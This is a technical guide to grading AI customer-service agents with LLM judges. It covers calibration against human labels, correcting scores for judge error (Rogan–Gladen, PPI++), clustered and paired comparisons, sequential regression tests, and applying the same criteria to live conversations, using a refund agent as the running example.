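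To find out why, Verma and colleagues gave two judges a reference that belonged to a different task. On hard requests, Gemini agreed with the program 78.9% of the time with either the right or the wrong reference, and 84.6% with none. The extra text seems to have changed how Gemini graded, almost regardless of its content. The researchers conclude instead that Gemini anchors on whatever reference it sees, but a judge that compared each plan with the answer to another task would have rejected almost every plan. QwQ-32B largely ignored the wrong reference.

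The program's scores are imperfect because it requires one order of calls even where the order doesn't matter. A person who reviewed its scores for 120 hard tasks agreed with 92.7% of them overall but only 82.5% of those for arguments. On these tasks, QwQ-32B matched the program best, while GPT-OSS-120B matched the person best, by almost five points. The benchmark also covers only plans, without a customer or tool responses.

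The safest reference for the refund is a short list of facts, such as the amount and the card, because a complete example conversation might lead the judge to penalise other valid ways of handling the request. The tester should calibrate the judge with the reference included.

### Leniency and strictness

The model behind a judge largely determines whether it tends to pass failed runs or fail successful ones. Wang and colleagues looked for trajectories that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. When the judges used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 errors were wrong passes. The judges often accepted unfinished work or overlooked a condition, such as "nearest" in a request for the nearest parking lot. When they used GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were wrong failures, often because the judges relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier.

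The instructions can make a judge more lenient too. When Verma and colleagues' judges had no reference, they gave full marks by default and deducted points for faults. Changing the default to half marks brought the two weakest agents' scores 4.1 and 5.6 points closer to the program's, and the other agents' scores at most one point closer. Weak agents' scores changed more because those agents make many errors, and under the original default the judge gave full marks whenever it missed one.

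Having the judge score each criterion separately can also improve its agreement with human graders. For one combination of judge and agent, this raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form assessment. For a second combination, it raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. The judge's temperature and its use of extended reasoning made almost no difference.

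However, small errors add up when a trial has to pass every criterion. If a judge wrongly fails each of five criteria 3% of the time, and these errors are independent, it will fail 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, of good trials. The tester should therefore measure the judge's error rate on the overall verdict as well as on each criterion. The error rates for each criterion show which instruction to revise.

### Claims that nothing supports

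A conversation can look successful because the customer thanks the agent for a refund it never made. *When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong* (Shourya, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on errors in tool use with 566 synthetic conversations, including many in which a satisfied user hasn't noticed a mistake. Judges running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4.1 assessed 86–93% of the ordinary conversations correctly. On those with a satisfied user and a hidden mistake, a method that looks for signs of satisfaction was right at most 2% of the time, and two broader methods were right 32–42% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but the customer's mood remains poor evidence of success, especially since simulated customers are easily pleased.

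One of the broader methods includes make-or-break criteria. A conversation that breaks one of these fails, however well it does otherwise. When the researchers gave these criteria ordinary weight, accuracy on the hidden mistakes fell from 32% to 11% with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The shop's sixth criterion, which forbids false statements, is make-or-break.

A more direct remedy is to make the judge compare each claim with a record of what happened. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, applied it to agents that look up information on websites. In one case, an agent reported what the health site WebMD says about burnout, although it had seen only a page of loosely related search results. Their judge works in three steps:

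1. It lists the text and other relevant details visible in each screenshot.
2. It matches each claim in the agent's answer, and each fact the agent had to check, to items on that list.
3. It decides whether those items support the claims.

With this method, the judge's verdicts matched people's 89–97% of the time, compared with 58–72% when the same model worked directly from the screenshots. The gain would probably be smaller for the shop, whose trajectories are already text. The first step can lose evidence. In one disagreement, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge's list omitted the relevant details.

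The best record of an agent's actions is a list of differences between the database before and after the trial. Ma and colleagues tell their judge to trust this list and the tool responses but not the agent's own account. Even with the same list, a GPT-5.4 judge marked 41% of the good trajectories as failures.

### Long trajectories

A judge can overlook the decisive moment in a long record. Giving Wang and colleagues' simple judge up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points, but accuracy fell again with 192 much smaller screenshots. When Jang and colleagues had a judge grade each step separately, it became more lenient but no better at telling good trajectories from bad ones. A single screen rarely shows that an earlier condition was never met.

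For the shop, extracting the relevant passages for each criterion makes more sense. Before giving a verdict on criterion 4, the judge can quote both the message where the agent stated the amount and the customer's reply, or write that either is missing. A person can check two quotations much faster than forty messages.

### Favouring the agent's own family

A judge may give higher scores to agents that run on a related model, but the evidence is mixed. In the MM-ToolSandBox study, the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher on average than the Gemini judge did, but scored other agents only 1.3 points higher. This could mean that the Qwen judge scores Qwen agents too high or that the Gemini judge scores them too low, because the comparison is between the two judges. The Claude judge showed no such pattern.

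Wang and colleagues compared judges with people, which is the better test. On trajectories that human graders had failed, the Qwen judge was 8.8 points less likely to wrongly pass agents from its own family than its treatment of other agents would predict. GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference. Verma and colleagues found no general favouritism in GPT-5.4 either, although it overrated the order of its own tool calls. The shop can compare the judge's wrong passes across agents in the calibration set or, like Han and colleagues, choose a judge from another family.

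### Panels

A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Verma and colleagues combined all six of their judges and did no better than with the best one alone, because the judges tended to fail on the same plans. Running one judge several times helps even less. Han and colleagues' judges changed their verdicts on only 2–3% of trajectories on regrading, so repetition removes a little noise but not consistent errors.

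A panel lets the tester choose how strict to be. Wang and colleagues combined their six methods, all running on GPT-5-mini. When a pass required three votes out of six, the panel passed 93.3% of the good trajectories, and 90.0% of its passes were correct. When a pass required five votes, the panel passed only 67.4% of the good trajectories, but 95.1% of its passes were correct. A shop would choose three votes to get a fair estimate of the success rate, but might prefer five if it needed examples of correct refunds to train a new agent.

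### Letting the judge answer "unknown"

In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) let judges answer "insufficient" when grading characters in a life-simulation game on 32 criteria, such as how they handle conflict. Two judges that read recorded sessions gave that answer in almost half the cases, usually because nobody in the session had started a quarrel or broken a promise.

The third judge joined the game as a family member and created the situations it needed. It gave a clear verdict in 92% of cases and agreed with people in 70%, compared with 33% and 40% for the other two. A refund tester can do something similar through the simulated customer. If few trials show whether the agent waits for agreement, the tester can instruct the customer to delay saying "yes".

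The "insufficient" option is useful only if the tester counts those answers. One of the judges that read recordings agreed with human graders on 64% of the cases they passed but only 8% of the cases they failed, with "insufficient" counted as a mismatch. Dropping the "insufficient" cases could hide that difference. As with a cache miss, the tester should report them as a third outcome and have a person grade them.

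### When people disagree

How to resolve a disagreement between graders depends on its cause. If one grader overlooked a message, they can settle it by discussion. If the trajectory lacks the necessary information, the right verdict is "unknown". If both graders read everything and still differ, the criterion is probably unclear, as it was for the customer who opened by asking for $25. Once the policy's owner has clarified the criterion, the graders should use it to regrade every affected trajectory. If they take a majority vote without changing the wording, the judge will still have to apply an unclear criterion without knowing how the majority interpreted it.

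Some disagreements between graders are matters of opinion. Han and colleagues asked people which of two successful trips the agent had handled more efficiently. Two annotators agreed on all 17 pairs that differed in the number of messages, but on only 78% of the 23 pairs that differed only in the number of tool calls. An extra call may be a waste of time or a sensible check. The shop should keep such qualities out of the pass mark and report the share of graders who approved, as it already does for clarity and politeness.

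Kappa between human graders can be low even when the criterion is clear, if most cases get the same label. Shourya and colleagues had annotators check whether each conversation matched its description. The annotators agreed 80.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.385. Since 191 of the 231 conversations did match, much of the agreement could have come from chance, which kappa corrects for. The tester should read the disputed cases before rewriting the criterion.

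### When to calibrate again

If the judge's model or instructions change, the tester can run the new judge on the same 200 trajectories without any new human grading, as long as nobody has used them to tune it. It is also worth rerunning the judge on a schedule, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. A change in the shop's policy takes more work, because it can make the human verdicts out of date, and those trajectories may then need to be graded again.

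Testers should collect new human grades for each new version of the agent, because it may fail in ways that the old trajectories don't contain. Suppose two people grade 40 of the new version's trajectories. If the judge is still as accurate as before, it should agree with them on about 34, and fewer than 29 would be a warning. A sample this small will reveal only a large decline in accuracy, so the tester should also read the disagreements. If the judge wrongly passed three trials in which the agent promised store credit that the shop doesn't offer, the judge's instructions need revision even if the total is normal.

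## Computing scores and comparing two versions

A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can use it to grade far more trials than people could. Suppose the shop runs version A of its refund agent on 1,000 trials, and the judge passes 600 of them. The agent's success rate is probably not 60%, because the judge fails some good trials and passes some bad ones.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

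The shop's judge passes 90% of good trials and fails 75% of bad ones, so it wrongly passes the other 25%. If θ is the agent's true success rate, the judge's pass rate should be

0.60 = 0.90 × θ + 0.25 × (1 − θ)

Solving this for θ gives the general formula:

true success rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For version A, this is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.65, or 53.8%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judges. The denominator, Youden's index, is the share of good trials the judge passes minus the share of bad trials it passes. A judge with an index of 0 passes good and bad trials equally often, so no formula can recover the true pass rate from its scores.

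The raw score can be too low as well as too high. With this judge, wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out when the agent truly succeeds in 71% of trials. The score is too high below that rate and too low above it, so an agent that succeeds in 90% of trials would score 83.5%. Raw scores also understate the difference between two versions, so a true gap of 10 points will appear as only 6.5.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

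If the judge were perfect, the 95% interval for a 60% pass rate on 1,000 independent trials would be ±3.0 points. The corrected score is less certain because it also depends on two error rates that the shop measured on just 200 trajectories. Each of the three estimates has a standard error, and the formula determines how strongly an error in each one changes the result:

| Estimate | Measured on | Standard error | Multiplied by | Effect on the score |
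|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 1,000 trials | 1.5 points | 1 / 0.65 | 2.4 points |
| Specificity | 80 bad trajectories | 4.8 points | (1 − 0.538) / 0.65 | 3.4 points |
| Sensitivity | 120 good trajectories | 2.7 points | 0.538 / 0.65 | 2.3 points |

The combined effect is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of ±9.3 points, or roughly 45% to 63%. For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted interval, which here runs from 44% to 63%. In their simulations with a similar judge, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few success rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

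Human labels are the bottleneck:

| Trials graded by the judge | Trajectories graded by people | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | ±9.3 points |
| 10,000 | 200 | ±8.2 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | ±7.4 points |
| 1,000 | 800 | ±6.2 points |

Doubling the human labels does more than running ten times as many trials.

However, if people graded 200 random trials of version A and the shop ignored the judge, the interval would be ±6.9 points, narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are at least 85%, even when it can grade unlimited trials. At 90%, the judge helps if the agent's true success rate is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

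### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids this choice by combining the human and judge verdicts on the same version. It takes the judge's average over many trials and adds the mean difference between the human and judge verdicts on the trials that have both:

estimate = judge's average on the other trials + mean of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled trials

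A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose the shop runs version A on 1,000 new trials, and people grade 200 of them, chosen at random. The people pass 112 of the 200. The judge passes 123, wrongly passing 22 and wrongly failing 11. The human grade minus the judge's grade therefore averages −11/200, or −5.5 percentage points. The judge passes 480 of the other 800 trials, or 60%, so the estimated pass rate for version A is 60% − 5.5 points, or 54.5%.

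A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other trials − judge's average on the labelled trials)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The method chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, here about 0.54. The judge passed 61.5% of the labelled trials but only 60% of the rest, which suggests that the random sample was slightly too easy. PPI++ therefore lowers the human average from 56% to 55.2%. These are the results of each method with the same 200 human labels:

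| Method | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 56.0% | ±6.9 points |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 53.7% | ±9.4 points |
| PPI | 54.5% | ±6.5 points |
| PPI++ | 55.2% | ±5.5 points |

To get the same precision from people alone, the shop would need about 310 labels instead of 200.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes GLIDE, an open-source library for these methods, and tests it on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations in which an AI agent may have acted unsafely. Experts labelled 52.5% of the conversations as risky, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 65.5%. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, computed the estimates, and repeated this 1,000 times. The confidence intervals contained the true rate as often as they should, and were 16–20% narrower than intervals computed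 from the 100 labels alone. Matching that width with expert labels alone would take 143 to 157 of them.

That saving is useful but modest, and more judge verdicts wouldn't increase it much. With simple random sampling, judge verdicts can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Here ρ was 0.59, so the limit was about 1.5. Sampling separately from each subject area, such as finance or programming, gave the largest gain. Asking people to concentrate on the cases where the judge was least confident worked about as well but took more effort.

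PPI needs labelled trials that represent the trials it scores. The shop's original calibration set doesn't, because the tester deliberately looked for failures. People passed 60% of that set and the judge passed 64%, so PPI would subtract 4 points from version A's raw score and give 56%. The correction with sensitivity and specificity gives 53.8%, which is right if the judge's error rates haven't changed. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, PPI was likewise biased when the success rate differed between the labelled and unlabelled trials, but their correction wasn't. The tester should therefore use PPI++ when the labelled trials are a random sample of the current version's trials, and the correction with sensitivity and specificity when the calibration set has extra failures.

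When labels are very scarce, another option is to estimate the success rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose this method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. It adds a little bias but reduces the variance. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence.

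### When a better score means a worse agent

The shop tests version B on 1,000 trials, and the judge passes 66%. If the judge makes the same errors on both versions, B's true success rate is (0.66 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 63.1%. That is 9.2 points better than A, with an interval of ±6.7 points, so the shop would release B with some confidence.

But suppose B writes more persuasively, and the judge catches only 60% of its bad trials, a specificity of 0.60. B's corrected score becomes (0.66 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.50, or 52.0%, slightly worse than A's. The two versions would score the same if the judge's specificity on B were 0.62. Using A's calibration for B adds an error equal to B's failure rate times the change in specificity, divided by Youden's index for A, which is 0.48 × 0.15 / 0.65, or 11 points. The interval of ±6.7 points doesn't include this error, because it is calculated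 as if the judge's error rates were the same for both versions.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same failure with real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions. Judges then read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the right one. Shared calibration applied error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

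| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from the true difference. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide, because the judge's Youden's index on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. Even PPI++ overstated Gemma's lead.

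Fiedler recommends checking whether Youden's index differs between the models before sharing a calibration set. This check would have given clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the interval for the difference included zero, yet shared calibration still produced a confident wrong answer. The check could also miss a real difference in the shop's case, because with 80 bad trials of each version, a drop in specificity from 0.75 to 0.60 would be statistically significant only about half the time.

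The judges in this study had an unusually hard task, and the models weren't agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) provides evidence closer to the shop's problem. It uses code changes from 35 published versions of a coding agent on 250 tasks. Automated tests had already shown which changes worked, and three judges read each task and change without seeing the test results. They accepted failed changes from the more capable half of the versions 21–26 percentage points more often than failed changes from the weaker half on the same tasks. A judge's specificity therefore tends to drop as the agent improves, because a better agent's failures are more convincing.

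Li then compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions, giving 60 comparisons across the three judges. In eight of them, the judge's scores showed a significant improvement that the tests couldn't confirm. One update lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.4 points, but two judges scored the newer version 8.0 and 9.6 points better.

Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. These judges were weak, typically accepting 40–66% of failed changes, so the correction divided by a Youden's index of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 and magnified every discrepancy. On web tasks, with more accurate judges, the error rose only from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The shop's index of 0.65 is better still, but an old calibration set remains a poor basis for a release decision. The tester needs human labels for both versions, and should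 also compare the two versions separately on the criteria that code grades, which the judge's errors don't affect.

### Where the variation comes from

The shop would also get a different score if it ran the test again, because the agent, the simulated customer and the judge all vary. Another tester would have written different tasks, too.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents' own behavior varies between runs by giving them tools that always return the same response to the same call. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. Yagubyan compared the lists of tools called in each pair of runs by counting the edits needed to turn one list into the other. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.87 for the tool lists and 0.69 for the arguments passed to the tools. For example, two refund runs might both call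 `get_order` and then `issue_refund`, but give different reasons for the refund.

Cases whose runs used similar tool sequences tended to succeed more often. The more consistent half of the cases had a success rate of 90%, and the other half 61%. Differences in tool arguments showed no clear link with success, and Yagubyan calls them benign. They may be benign in search phrases and message texts, but not in the amount passed to `issue_refund`. The models tested, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, have since been replaced, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

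Rerunning the judge on saved trajectories shows how much scores vary because of the judge alone. When Ma and colleagues did this three times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 points. Three complete reruns, with a new agent run and a new simulated user each time, gave a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Three runs are too few to measure either figure well, but on this benchmark the judge's inconsistency was clearly not negligible compared with the other sources of variation.

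Replacing the judge has a much larger effect. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separated the variation in scores on two chat benchmarks into parts due to the question, the model's answer and the judge. Each judge had its own fixed level of strictness, and on one benchmark these differences accounted for over 94% of the uncertainty in the final score. Adding questions doesn't average out these differences, because they apply to every question. The choice of simulated customer has a similar effect. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, it could change an agent's score by nearly nine points. Scores also varied more between runs when Sonnet 3.7 played the customer (a standard deviation of 3.3 points) than when GPT-4o did (1.2 points).

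An interval accounts only for what the tester allowed to vary. If one judge and one simulated customer handled all 1,000 trials, the interval doesn't include how much the score would change with others. The tester can rerun a sample of the tasks with a second model in each role and report the change in score separately.

### Repeated trials are not independent

The ±3.0 points for version A was calculated for 1,000 unrelated trials. If the shop instead runs 200 tasks five times each, trials of the same task will resemble each other, because some tasks are harder than others. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation that lies between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting it for agents, since a low value shows that an agent behaves inconsistently across trials of the same task.

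Clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of trials per task and r is the intraclass correlation. With k = 5 and r = 0.5, the factor is 3. The 1,000 trials then give only as much precision as 333 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±3.0 to ±5.3 points. When the interval also includes the correction for the judge's errors, clustering widens it from ±9.3 to ±11.4 points.

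Repeating the same tasks soon adds little precision. One trial of each of the 200 tasks gives ±6.8 points, five give ±5.3, and even an unlimited number would give ±4.8. A trial of a new task therefore improves the estimate of the success rate more than another trial of an old one, although measuring pass^k still requires repeated trials. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, runs 213 scenarios five times each, for a total of 1,065 trials, but the sample size for generalising to new scenarios is 213.

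If the shop only wants to know how the agent does on these 200 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the interval is ±2.1 points. The report should state whether the interval applies only to these tasks or to the wider set they were drawn from.

A bootstrap accounts for clustering without a formula. The program draws 200 tasks at random from the 200, with repeats allowed, and computes the score. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The program should draw whole tasks, each with all of its trajectories. Wang and colleagues did this when they calculated intervals for their 30 judges, with one to four trajectories per task. The tester should do the same with the calibration set if it contains several trajectories of one task.

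### Comparing versions on the same tasks

The shop should run both versions on the same tasks, with the same starting state and customer instructions. Suppose people grade one trial of each version on 200 tasks:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 98 | 10 |
| A fails | 26 | 66 |

Version A succeeds on 54% of the tasks and version B on 62%. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 8 points ±9.6, which is inconclusive. In a paired comparison, the tester computes the difference on each task. It is zero on the 164 tasks where the versions had the same result, +1 on the 26 where only B succeeded and −1 on the 10 where only A did. The average is still 8 points, but the interval is ±5.8, so B is probably better. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

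When each task has several trials, the tester averages each version's trials on a task and then takes the difference between the two averages. This also accounts for the clustering. Miller recommended paired differences and clustered standard errors for evaluating language models in 2024. Recent evaluations that use both include *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports.

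Pairing doesn't remove the judge's bias towards one version. To correct that, people can grade both versions on a random subset of tasks, and the tester can apply PPI++ to the differences. The judge saves fewer labels in a comparison than it does for a single score. Two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are few differences to detect, and the judge has to grade both trials correctly each time. When Li simulated such audits with 80 tasks, adding the judge made the interval only 5% narrower for the coding agents and 13% narrower for the web agents. For a close decision between two versions, most of the precision has to come from grading by people or code.

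### How many trials a regression test needs

A regression is a change that makes the agent worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes tests with three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If the shop requires a success rate of 85%, the agent passes when its whole interval is at or above 85% and fails when its whole interval is below 85%. An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials has an interval of 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 trials, the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, and the agent passes.

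To compare a new version with the old one, the tester chooses the smallest drop worth detecting, δ. The number of trials for each version is then

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ is the rate after the drop. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real drop. For an agent that now succeeds 90% of the time:

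| Drop to detect | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 80% | 215 |
| From 90% to 85% | 746 |
| From 90% to 88% | 4,188 |

These numbers assume independent trials and perfect grading. The shop's judge would score a fall from 90% to 80% as a fall from 83.5% to 77%. Detecting that takes 639 trials per version instead of 215, even if the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number needed. If only the old version succeeds on 12% of tasks and only the new version succeeds on 2%, 112 tasks are enough with perfect grading.

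Many teams run far fewer trials and treat "no significant difference" as proof that nothing got worse. With 100 trials of each version, the test would miss a drop from 90% to 85% about 72% of the time. Under Bhardwaj's rule, a version therefore passes only if the test had enough trials to detect the drop. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

A sequential test can save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester can't simply repeat an ordinary test after every batch and stop at the first significant result, because each look is another chance of a false alarm. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents, sets its limits with this in mind. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with the same error rates as before:

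1. The score starts at 0.
2. Each success subtracts 0.118, which is the logarithm of 0.9/0.8.
3. Each failure adds 0.693, which is the logarithm of 0.2/0.1.
4. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Until then, the test continues.

Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row are enough for a fail. On average, the test takes about 54 trials whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with 102 for a test of fixed length. Bhardwaj's example puts the average at 34 trials for an agent at 80%, but the paper's formula gives 54. The test takes longest for an agent near 85%, at about 80 trials on average. The tester should draw a new task at random for each trial, since five attempts at one hard task could fail a good agent. The test treats the 90% as a fixed standard, so if that figure is an estimate from the old version's trials,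 the result doesn't account for its uncertainty.

*AgentAssay* also looks for changes in behaviour, such as which tools the agent calls and how many steps it takes. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method detected regressions 86% of the time in a setting where pass rates detected none. But a change in behaviour need not be a regression. A new version that checks the order after each refund would behave differently and be safer, so the tester should read some trajectories before deciding whether a change is a regression.

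If a shop tests ten types of request separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but detecting a real drop in any one type of request then takes more trials.

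## Using the same criteria before and after release

After the shop releases its refund agent, it wants to know whether real refunds go as well as the test ones did. It can grade live conversations with the same criteria, except for those that need an answer key, because live conversations don't have one.

### Criteria with and without an answer key

Three of the seven refund criteria never needed the key. A judge can tell from any trajectory whether the customer agreed before the refund, whether the agent's claims match the policy and the tool responses, and whether the agent was clear and polite. The other four mention the lamp, the $25 or the card, so the tester has to restate them as general rules:

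| Criterion | On the prepared task | On a live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One correct refund | Code looks for $25 for the lamp on card A | Code compares each refund with the price, card and delivery date in the order, and a judge checks that the customer wanted that item refunded |
| 2. Nothing else changed | Code compares the whole database with the answer key | Code lists the agent's calls that changed data, and a judge checks that the customer's request required each one |
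| 3. No attempt at a wrong refund | Code looks for any other item or amount | The same checks as for criterion 1, applied to rejected calls too |
| 4. Customer agreed first | Code finds the call and a judge reads the messages before it | The same |
| 5. Customer told the amount and card | Judge looks for $25 and the original card | Judge compares the message with the refund that went through |
| 6. No contradicted claims | Judge | The same |
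| 7. Clear and polite | Judge | The same |

The restated rules are weaker because they can't use the answer key. If `get_order` returns the wrong price for the lamp, a refund of that price passes every live check, whereas comparing it with the key would have caught the error. A judge also has to infer from the customer's messages what they wanted.

Live conversations vary, so each rule must state when it applies. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at the bank Nubank that checked whether the support agent had collected a delivery address before sending a new card. The judge's first instructions didn't exclude conversations in which nobody needed a card, so it failed those too. It was right 69% of the time, while always giving the more common verdict would have been right 78% of the time. Longer instructions, which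 had the judge first check whether a card was going to a new address, raised its accuracy to 89%, although the test set held only about 27 conversations.

*Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea throughout its rubric for DoorDash's grocery assistant. The judge first decides which checks apply to a conversation, then marks each as passed or failed. For example, it checks quantities only if the cart has items, and it counts an item only if the log shows that the assistant selected it. None of the checks needs a stored answer. Cart completeness, overall success and truthful claims are critical, so failing any of them fails the whole conversation.

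After the team revised the judge's instructions with an automatic optimiser, the judge's agreement with people rose from 84.1% to 91.4%. These figures match the plain average of three of the rubric's four areas, leaving out safety, where the judge and people agreed in every case before and after the revision. Agreement was lowest on personalisation, at 80.2%, probably because a judge has to decide which of a customer's past preferences matter today.

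When most checks don't apply, an agent can again pass by doing nothing, as it could on some τ-bench tasks. The shop therefore needs one more criterion for live use, that the agent either did what the customer asked or explained which rule prevented it. The shop should also report how often the judge marks each check as not applicable, because a judge that does this whenever a case is difficult will raise the score.

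### One definition and one judge

The shop can keep all of this in one versioned file. For each criterion, the file holds the general rule, the conditions under which it applies, the evidence the judge may use, and the judge's model and instructions. A prepared task adds its own facts, such as the lamp and the $25. If someone rewords a rule, the version number changes, and the shop regrades a sample of older conversations under the new wording. Otherwise, lower scores caused by a stricter rule would look like a decline in the agent's performance.

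The same judge can grade both simulated and real conversations, but it has less information about the real ones. It doesn't have the answer key or the private instructions given to the simulated customer. It may also be unable to compare the database before and after the conversation, because other customers and employees are changing the same database. Names and card numbers may be masked. However, the shop can eventually see things that no simulation provides, such as whether the customer wrote again within a week or disputed the charge.

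The shop can grade its prepared trials twice to measure how much the missing information reduces the judge's accuracy. Code grades them with the answer key, and the judge grades them with only the information it would have after release. The disagreements show which errors the judge will miss after release. People still need to grade a random sample of live conversations, because the judge's error rates may differ there.

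Commey (2026) proposes in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that the checks from the test suite also be run on production traffic, and that a gap between the two scores be treated as a sign of a regression. This works best for detecting changes over time. A constant gap may only mean that exchanges make up a larger share of real requests than of the test suite, so the shop should compare scores for the same type of request, such as refunds, before it looks for a fault in the agent.

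### Choosing which live conversations to grade

As with the calibration set, a random sample of conversations contains few failures, and a sample chosen to find failures distorts the success rate. The shop can use both kinds of sample if it records how it chose each conversation.

Suppose the shop handles 5,000 refund conversations in a week, and in 400 of them the customer contacts the shop again within seven days. The tester samples 200 conversations from this group and 200 from the other 4,600. The agent succeeded in 50% of the first sample and 90% of the second. The first group makes up only 8% of all conversations, so the correct estimate of the overall success rate is 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 90% = 86.8%, rather than the plain average of 70%.

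Customer ratings alone are a poor basis for sampling, since only some customers leave one. They also measure something different from the judge's verdict.

### Judges and real users' satisfaction

Trendyol, a large Turkish shopping site, has an assistant that uses earlier questions and answers to answer product questions. Users can mark an answer as satisfactory or not and, if not, choose a reason. In *Whom to Trust?*, Türkmen and Keleş (2026) compared these marks with the verdicts of four judges in a study of about 150,000 interactions. Users were satisfied 77.2% of the time.

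| Judge | Rated satisfactory | Agreement with users | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 73.5% | 0.20 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.27 |

A judge that called every answer satisfactory would have agreed with users 77.2% of the time, more often than any of the four judges did. Three of the four estimated the overall satisfaction rate to within four percentage points, but they were often wrong about which users were satisfied.

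The judges and the users also faulted answers for different reasons. Users called 62% of the answers they disliked incomplete and 14% misleading. The judges called 37–59% of the answers they rejected incomplete and 39–62% misleading. Users can't see the material the assistant worked from, so a confident but unsupported answer may satisfy them. When that material was barely relevant to the question, users were still satisfied 61% of the time, while the judges approved 35–53% of the answers.

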